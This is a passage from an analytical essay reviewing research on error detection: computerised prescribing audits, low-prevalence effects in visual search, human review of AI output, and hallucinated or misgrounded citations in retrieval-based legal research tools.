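The pharmacists labelled an error "system-related" if the software's design had contributed to it and a gap in the doctor's knowledge was an unlikely explanation. In a typical case, the doctor selected a drug unrelated to the patient's illness that was next to a likely choice on the menu. The pharmacists found 358 such errors, 35% of all errors on the computer wards. Without them, the clinical rate would have dropped to 83 per 100 admissions, well below the rate on paper. So the software probably prevented some clinical errors, but it introduced more than it prevented.

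*The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed the same 629 admissions and counted 493 system-related errors, 135 more than before. The new count included 135 timing errors, a type missing from the earlier list. One cause of these errors was a default time of 8:00. If a doctor ordered a daily antibiotic at three in the afternoon and didn't change the default, the patient got the first dose the next morning.

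Wrong selections from a menu made up 43% of the 493. Another 21% came from editing an existing or pre-written order, and 32% involved tasks that paper prescribing had not required, such as setting a reminder to take off a skin patch. One doctor ordered the steroid methylprednisolone for injection into a vein but picked the oily form, which must never be injected into a vein. The software displayed a warning about this mistake, and the doctor overrode it.

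Ward staff had noticed only 66 of the 493 errors (13%) before the auditors found them, and only three of the 11 serious ones. These figures may slightly understate what staff would have caught, because the auditors sometimes reached a chart before the ward pharmacist did. A larger problem is that the auditors could not detect when a doctor had picked the wrong drug if that drug was a believable treatment for the patient's condition. The count therefore leaves out the selection errors that are hardest to detect, and the true share that staff caught could be lower than 13%.

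### Koppel's catalogue of error risks

Researchers had warned about such errors years earlier. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) listed 22 ways the ordering system at a 750-bed American teaching hospital made it easier to make mistakes. The researchers interviewed staff, watched them work and surveyed 261 junior doctors.

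Some of the risks came from doctors mistaking stock information for medical guidance. The screen listed doses in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug usually taken at 20 or 30 mg, some doctors took 10 mg for the normal dose. Other risks came from the layout. Doctors could have to go through 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, and the patient's name did not appear on every screen. In the survey, 55% of the doctors said that in the past three months they had had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for, and 23% said it happened at least a few times a week.

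AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the study, cautioned that one hospital's experience with one product might not apply elsewhere. Critics added that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had stopped using it. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limitation. They recorded the risks doctors perceived instead of counting errors, and had no paper system for comparison. Their summary also overstates the survey results. It says that three quarters of the doctors had observed "each of these error risks", but the survey results cover only ten of the 22 risks, and the shares in the published table range from 51% to 92%.

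These objections are fair, and the study can't show whether the hospital had more errors than it would have had on paper. Its list of the ways the software caused errors has better support. The Sydney auditors studied two other, newer products and found hundreds of errors caused by menus and awkward workflows.

### Did missed errors and harm go down?

On the three Sydney wards, switching to computers removed 278 procedural errors per 100 admissions and added a net 36 clinical errors, or 13% of the number removed. The added errors may not involve the same orders as the removed ones, but the break-even test still applies because it depends only on the number of errors. If staff caught 13% of clinical errors both before and after the switch, the number of missed errors rose only if staff had been catching more than about 89% of the procedural errors on paper. Including the 135 timing errors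 lowers that threshold to about 82%.

Westbrook and colleagues did not report how many procedural errors staff caught. An unreadable order is hard to overlook, but unclear orders made up only 12% of the procedural errors on these wards. Another 34% were incomplete orders, and 54% broke legal or procedural rules, many of which nurses could presumably work around. Staff seem unlikely to have corrected nine in ten procedural errors, so the number they missed probably fell.

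This still holds when errors are weighted by severity. About 2.5% of procedural errors on paper were serious, as were 2% to 3% of system-related errors. The total number of serious errors is more direct evidence. Even if staff missed every serious error on the computer wards, they would miss 14 per 100 admissions. That would be worse than before only if they had caught more than 45% of serious errors on paper.

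Part of the missing information comes from a later trial at an Australian children's hospital, where wards switched to computers in random order over 11 weeks. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (2022), Westbrook, Li and colleagues reviewed 35,260 orders and checked the records for signs that staff had noticed each clinical error.

| | On paper | First 70 days on computer | One year later |
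|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical errors per 100 orders | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Share that staff noticed | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| Unnoticed clinical errors per 100 orders | 13.2 | 14.9 | 9.7 |

The last row is calculated from the other two and is not adjusted for differences between the patients in each period. Checking does not seem to have weakened, because the share that staff noticed almost doubled. Some of that increase may only reflect better records, since a computer can log a correction that a nurse or pharmacist might once have made by phone.

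The trial's results on danger to patients are less encouraging. Adjusted for patients' ages and other factors, the rate of errors that could have caused significant harm rose by 62% in the first 70 days. A year later it had returned to roughly the level on paper. Panels of clinicians also looked for actual harm, and linked it to 1.45 errors per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 in the first 70 days. Those rates are based on only 14 and 26 errors, too few to reveal a modest change, and the panels did not assess harm at one year.

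*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) followed the same hospital for four years. Potentially harmful errors of all kinds fell from 4.7 per 100 orders just after the switch to 3.4 at one year and 2.6 at four years. The technology's share of these errors went from 31% to 26% and then 43%. It was higher at four years than at the start because other errors had fallen faster. The rate of technology-related errors fell from 1.5 to 1.1 per 100 orders, though that drop was not statistically significant. The four-year total is about 30% below the 3.7 per 100 orders that the earlier trial found on paper, but this comparison is also not adjusted for differences between patients. The technology still accounted for most of the worst remaining errors, including 21 of the 26 that reviewers graded "major"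 at four years.

Evidence from other hospitals is broadly similar. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, cites an earlier review that found computerised ordering combined with decision support (software that offers warnings or advice) reduced injuries from drugs in emergency departments. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, also from 2025, pooled 12 trials and found fewer medication errors with electronic tools than with usual care. Those trials tested alerts, decision support and online teaching for doctors, so they provide little evidence about the move from paper itself.

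Computerised prescribing probably passes the break-even test once staff have had about a year to get used to it. Errors clearly fell, and missed errors very likely did too. Nobody has shown that harm fell in the Australian hospitals, and the risk to patients at the children's hospital seems to have increased in the first weeks.

### Making a wrong choice visible

Giving doctors fewer selections to make can reduce selection errors. The Cerner system steered doctors towards complete pre-written orders, while most MedChart users built each order field by field. Selection errors occurred 22 times per 100 admissions with Cerner and 38 times with MedChart, about 1.7 times as often. Westbrook and colleagues describe the difference as fourfold, but their figure compares the odds that a system-related error was a selection error, not the rate per admission.

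Pre-written orders have their own hard-to-notice failure, in which a doctor accepts a standard dose that doesn't suit the patient. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* reports that pharmacists had to correct such orders. Cerner also had more system-related errors overall than MedChart (101 per 100 admissions against 71), so its design was not simply the safer one.

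After the Sydney study, the hospitals moved common choices to the top of long menus and changed some default times. MedChart's maker put pre-written orders on the first prescribing screen. The researchers expected errors to fall but did not repeat the audit, so the effect is unknown.

Alerts have a mixed record. MedChart warned doctors about duplicate treatments, and duplicates not attributed to the software fell by 70%, compared with 38% on the paper wards at the other hospital. Cerner's warnings about dangerous drug combinations made no measurable difference. At one of the hospitals, senior doctors on ward rounds often chose a drug and told a junior colleague to enter it, so the doctor who chose it never saw the alert. When Raban and colleagues re-entered 428 technology-related errors into the children's hospital's software five years after the switch, its safeguards addressed about a third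 of them and blocked only ten outright.

Hospitals also need to find the errors that remain, and staff reports are a poor way to do it. Macquarie University describes a study of two Sydney hospitals that found no relationship between the number of incidents staff reported and the actual rate of medication errors. Hospitals can instead search the software's logs for orders that doctors quickly cancelled. If a doctor cancels an order within ten minutes and places it for a different patient within the next ten, the first order was probably for the wrong patient. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, applied this "retract-and-reorder" method to 21.4 million orders from one year at a large American health system. They found that doctors had cancelled and re-entered 11,537 orders for another patient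 and 112,114 with a changed detail such as the dose. To test new versions of the measure, the researchers phone doctors soon after such a cancellation and ask whether the original order was a mistake.

Designers can also use the method to test a change. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that, at a children's hospital system, the odds of such an event were 40% lower when the patient's record included a photograph. The comparison was not randomised, though it adjusted for differences between patients, prescribers and circumstances.

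A lower count could mean that doctors made fewer errors or that they noticed fewer. When the screen shows the patient's photograph, the first explanation is more plausible, because a face should make a mix-up easier to notice. But a doctor who never realises that an order went to the wrong patient won't cancel it, so the method cannot count the wrong-patient orders most likely to do harm.

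## Inspectors searching for rare targets

At the Australian children's hospital, staff noticed a larger share of prescribing errors after the move to computers, so checking did not weaken there. Experiments on visual search are more worrying. People who look for weapons in baggage or tumours in X-rays tend to miss a larger share of them when there are fewer to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of images that contain a target. It occurs because people search differently when targets are rare, even though the targets are no better hidden.

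*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, *Nature*, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, loosely modelled on baggage X-rays, and pressed one of two keys to report whether each contained a tool. They could look for as long as they liked, and the computer told them after each answer whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

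People still missed fewer tools in total when tools were rarer. At those miss rates, they would miss 35 tools in 1,000 pictures at 50% prevalence, 16 at 10% and 3 at 1%, because the number of tools falls fiftyfold while the miss rate rises only fourfold. Weaker checking does more damage when a failure stays as common as before. This happens with subtle errors when a safety measure removes only the obvious ones. Some of the experiments on remedies help to show whether people then check less carefully for every kind of error.

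### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of the effect, in which searchers have two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long they look before they answer "nothing there". The criterion, a term from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements, is how much evidence they want before they call something a target. When almost every image is empty, the quitting threshold drops and the criterion rises. The criterion is separate from sensitivity, which is how well the searcher can tell targets from harmless objects.

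A screener who raises the criterion for stopping a bag will miss more weapons, as a simple example shows. Suppose the screener's impression of how dangerous each bag is can be scored as a number. Harmless bags score 0 on average and bags with a weapon score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The screener stops any bag that scores above the criterion. The last column assumes 1,000 bags, ten of them with a weapon.

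| Criterion | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total errors in 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 67 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 9 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 0.1% | 6 |

The screener's eyesight is the same in every row. Moving the criterion from 1.5 to 2.5 is enough to reproduce the rise in misses that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found, and it cuts total errors by 86%. A screener who thought a needless bag search was as bad as a missed weapon would be right to raise the criterion to 3.0 and miss half the weapons. The shift is a sensible response to rare targets unless misses are far worse than false alarms, as they are at an airport.

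Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift in the criterion (1.8 standard deviations) but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

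### Slips of the finger

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of the misses are slips. After hundreds of empty pictures, people press "absent" out of habit and realise a moment later that they saw the tool. To test this, they had 20 volunteers search 1,400 pictures each and gave half of the volunteers a key that reversed their previous answer.

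| Pictures containing a tool | Missed without the correction key | Missed with the correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. Volunteers without the key also slowed down just after a miss, although nobody had told them about it, which suggests that they often knew they had made a mistake.

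Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves, but ten people per group are too few to establish that. Even with the correction key, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, and each person saw only 20 tools in the 2% condition. Wolfe's group had given volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and misses stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the forced delay might have been too short to overcome the habit.

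They also doubted that hasty key presses explain misses in radiology, since a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working breast-screening clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

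Apart from prevalence, the laboratory differed from the clinic in that the six knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, though people who know they are being tested may also try harder. The result is still hard to attribute to accidental responses.

Mitroff later found that detection dropped steeply for very rare targets in data from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game. As the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Because the rare and common items were different, some of the gap could come from the rarest ones being harder to recognise.

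### Where the effect did not appear

In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence did not increase missed lesions even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that radiologists' overall accuracy did not depend on prevalence. When they reanalysed the data five years later, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had varied with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in the criterion.

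Feedback explains some of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that gave people feedback after every image. When targets are rare, that feedback is nearly always "correct, nothing there", which teaches people to expect nothing. In studies of road hazards, face matching and cancer cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets.

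The laboratory figures may exaggerate how far people who check AI output would relax, because these people seldom find out whether each answer was right. But the effect doesn't require feedback, since the volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment had none. Knowing the prevalence may be enough. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The experimenters told the students the share of cancerous cells before each block and gave no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

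A majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse. A vote cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but these students all leaned towards "healthy". When the average reader misjudges cancerous cells more than half the time, adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Bursts of targets and inserted test images

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target did remove the effect, but a screener working that way would flag something in every bag. The effect came back when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

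*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007 and that only one helped people find rare targets. That remedy placed short runs of images with many targets and feedback among longer runs with few targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports a similar benefit for newly trained airport screeners, who found more banned objects in a set that contained many of them and still did better in the next set, where the objects were rare again.

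Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection systems, which add a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tell the screener straight away that it was a test. Airports use the results to train screeners and to identify those who need more training. Becker and colleagues tested whether such images also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Inserting 50 test images with feedback among 150 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

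In another experiment, with 160 students, some saw test images that contained only one of the two letters. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. An airport that tests its screeners only with images of guns might therefore do little to help them find explosives.

This finding also suggests that a safety measure that removes obvious errors should not make subtle ones much harder to find. If frequent Ts do not help people find rare Os, then taking away the Ts should not hurt much either. Readers who no longer come across invented court cases might check for misdescribed ones no better or worse than before. Wolfe's group had a similar result in 2007, when adding a common kind of target did not help people find a rare kind. Both results come from simple search tasks, though, and a student who finds a T does not have the reason for suspicion that a lawyer has about the rest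 of a brief after finding an invented case.

Inserted images also take up time that checkers could spend in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. In labelling work, platforms already mix in images with known answers, so raising the share of targets among them takes little extra work. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20%. Labellers missed fewer of those cancerous cells when half of the known images were cancerous than when 20% were.

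### People checking AI output

Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, long before these experiments. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises her argument, which drew on aviation. Designers automate a task to remove human error, but they add their own errors and leave a person to watch for them. People are bad at passive watching, and their skill fades without practice. Yet the more the machine does, the more skilled judgement the remaining cases need.

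Automation complacency is the habit of checking a machine too little because it is usually right. It resembles the low-prevalence effect, but it also involves trust in whoever or whatever did the work. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traced complacency to how people divide their attention and found that people skip checks most often when they have a lot else to think about.

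In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the radiologists' deference to the wrong ones. Ten cases are also little experience compared with months of using a real product.

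Other recent studies planted errors in AI work without first building up trust. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

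The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Warnings may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment with about 200 people, some of whom were warned that the AI could be wrong. Afterwards, 93% of those who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't.

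People can correct the same error less when they believe an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, and attributed the score to either an AI or a person. PsyPost reports that when the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they thought the score came from an AI. When the score was too generous, the supposed source made no difference.

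None of these results shows that people miss more AI errors as the errors become rarer. A direct test would plant the same errors among different numbers of correct outputs. Dratsch's radiologists and the experts in *EduPanel* each worked at a single, high error rate. For the radiologists, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and for the experts, about a quarter of the ratings were. Both groups still missed many errors, so reviewers of AI output can have low catch rates even when errors are common.

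The lower the catch rate, the less it can fall. The experts in *EduPanel* missed 56% of the errors. If a better AI made 44% fewer errors of the same kind, no more would get through than before, even if the experts stopped checking. If the AI improved only on other kinds of errors, any drop in the experts' catch rate would increase the number they missed.

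## Legal research and question answering with retrieved documents

A language model that answers from memory can make up its sources. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection, such as a database of court decisions, and passes the documents it finds to the model along with the user's question. This should make invented cases rare, but the model can still misread a real one.

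### Search and generation

The search step begins before anyone asks a question, when the software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It later converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems then use a second model to reorder these passages and keep only the best few. In the generation step, the language model receives the question and the chosen passages and writes an answer.

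Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of this kind and sorted its errors into 16 types by the stage that caused them. When they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because the passage referred to "the country" instead of naming the Philippines. When they asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium, no document had the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange". In another case, the software had cut a document just after the sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform, and the model replied that its passages did not specify the platform.

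The failure in the stock exchange answer is harder to detect than the one in the reply about the travel company, after which the user knows to look elsewhere. A link to a real document would make the stock exchange answer even more convincing.

### A test of three legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, the companies that dominate American legal research. Of the Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without search. The tests ran from March to May 2024, so they describe an early generation of these products.

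The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, which kept them from choosing questions after seeing what the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, some of them from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 were based on a false premise.

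People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that its sources supported it. For example, a correct answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The researchers called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They called it incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. A separate grader agreed with the original label on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

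| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, all hallucinated less often, but the Thomson Reuters products did so partly by answering less. Counting only answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, about 44% for Westlaw and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues likewise found that the Thomson Reuters products' answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

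Ask Practical Law AI seems to differ from GPT-4 mainly in giving fewer wrong answers and refusing much more often, which is the reverse of conversion. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess where it might otherwise have declined. They also compared whole products, so they could not isolate the effect of retrieval.

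### Real cases that do not support the claim

In the test, the tools produced many misgrounded citations, in which a real source does not support the claim attached to it. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. That case exists, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it.

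As with the *Farris* brief, looking up the citations does not expose these errors, because the cases exist. The reader has to open each case and separate what the court decided from what one side argued. This check can still miss an error if a later decision has overturned the case, because the cited document will support the claim even though the claim is wrong.

Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. That is plausible, but they base it on the work involved in checking and did not ask lawyers to look for either kind. Their labels also don't show how common each kind was. They graded sources only for correct answers, so a false statement is labeled "incorrect" whether it cites an invented case or misdescribes a real one. Someone could count each kind in the half of the questions they have released with graded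 answers.

Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Of Westlaw's hallucinations, 61% involved a reasoning error, which a better search engine would not fix. In these cases, the model often had a relevant document but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Westlaw puts a red flag on any case that is no longer good law on some point. In numerous answers, its AI tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out any red-flagged case, though they could not inspect the product to confirm this. If they are right, a feature meant to keep bad law out of answers made the error harder to detect, because it removed the flagged citation but left the rule in place.

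### The vendors' reply

LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. A spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for searching for cases and statutes. After the researchers added the Westlaw tool, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees.

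The objection is partly fair, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say that their rates do not estimate errors in everyday use. But Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its graded answers, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promises only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A tool could meet that standard and still be wrong on 17% of questions, because a link to a real case is enough even if the tool misstates what the case says. Lexis+ AI may not have met the standard either, since Magesh and colleagues cite a user's report from 2024 that it had listed cases dated 2025.

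Mike Dahn, who heads Westlaw's product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that inaccurate answers "can typically be quickly identified" by using the references in an answer and Westlaw's own checking tools. If so, the quiet errors matter much less, but he gave no measurements. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* cites contrary experience at the law firm Paul Weiss, which tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing firm measures of the time it saved, because checking its output was so much work.

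### Newer tools and recent court filings

Later tests show higher accuracy, though on different products and questions. LLRX summarises a report by the testing company Vals AI, which examined tools as they stood in July 2025. Three legal research products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was therefore about as accurate as the specialised products, and all four tools still got about one question in five wrong.

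*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Court records show which errors judges notice. Charlotin's database held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. Of the 50 most recent, 42 involved invented material, 28 involved misrepresented sources and 14 involved false quotations. Many fell into more than one of these groups, and two were unclassified. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found much the same order in cases up to December 2025, with invented citations the most common.

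These counts are weak evidence of how often AI tools make each error, because the database includes only errors that a court found, and invented cases are the easiest to find. Of the 28 entries with a misrepresented source, 26 also had invented material. This may be because an invented case makes judges and opposing lawyers suspicious of the other citations. The overlap could also arise simply because careless filings tend to contain both kinds of error. We can't tell which explanation is right from these records, partly because most entries do not identify the AI tool.

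Misused sources from retrieval tools reach the courts, as happened with the *Farris* brief. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Declining to answer

A model with retrieval should decline to answer when neither the retrieved passages nor its own knowledge contains the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models do this. They call the retrieved passages sufficient context if they support a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another sentence mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The definition does not require the supported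 answer to be true, so that a system can apply it without knowing the right answer.

The questions came from three datasets. FreshQA (452 questions) covers facts that change over time, while Musique and HotpotQA (500 questions from each) include many questions that require combining facts from several passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, classified each context as sufficient or not. Its labels had matched human labels on 93% of a separate set of 115 examples. About 77% of the FreshQA questions had sufficient context, compared with 45% of the Musique questions.

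Adding documents made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. A drop like this isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that has received the answer ought to give it. The trouble comes when the documents fall short. Joren and colleagues give the results for the 52 of the 115 human-labelled examples in which they did:

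| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |

With sufficient context, the same models answered 3% to 25% of questions incorrectly. The sample is small and these models date from 2024, but more recent work suggests that the problem persists. *RefusalBench*, a 2026 test of when models decline to answer from documents, found that models made the right decision less than half the time on questions involving several documents.

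### Passages that support a wrong answer

Sometimes a search returns a passage that answers the question wrongly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) introduces a test called GRAB-RAG to compare this with a search that finds nothing useful. The test uses the same questions in both conditions, so any difference in results comes from the passages.

Setiawan's software made each misleading passage by replacing the answer in a correct passage with a different answer of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the passage alone. The model received the edited passage with four others that were on topic but did not contain the answer. In the missing-evidence condition, all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer. A clean edit was possible for 532 of the 1,000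 questions.

Setiawan tested small versions of three open models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and told them to decline if the passages they were given did not contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the time on average when one passage supported a wrong answer, with a range of 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and question set. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the right answer from memory in only 3%.

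The models had followed their instructions fairly well. They were told to check whether the passages contained enough information, and the edited passage did. It also counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition.

The models did better on HotpotQA than on the other set, Natural Questions, whose questions mostly depend on a single fact. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in a chain of connected facts often leaves a contradiction that a model can notice, whereas an error that fits the surrounding text does not.

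The largest of the three models Setiawan tested has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which he did not test. Earlier research he cites found that leading models of about 2024 also readily accepted a false passage if it was coherent, but that research did not test whether the models would decline to answer.

### Are loud failures turning into quiet ones?

Retrieval could make failures harder to detect in two ways. The model might cite a real case in a wrong answer where it would otherwise have invented one, and it might give a wrong answer with a source to a question it would otherwise have declined.

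In Joren and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no documents, so every wrong answer it gave with documents replaced a refusal. Users can hardly overlook a refusal, so the break-even conversion share is close to zero. But with documents, users also gained correct answers to about 78% of the questions. The model can therefore have been wrong on at most about 22%.

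Retrieval can turn refusals into wrong answers, but it can also correct answers that were already wrong, and sometimes it corrects more than it adds. Joren and colleagues give a full breakdown for Mistral 7B, a small open model. On Musique, adding documents reduced its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8% of questions, and its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. For users to miss more errors with documents than without, the share of wrong answers they overlooked would have to be more than about 7% larger on Musique and 37% larger on HotpotQA. Seeing a source beside the answer might have that effect, but the study did not involve readers.

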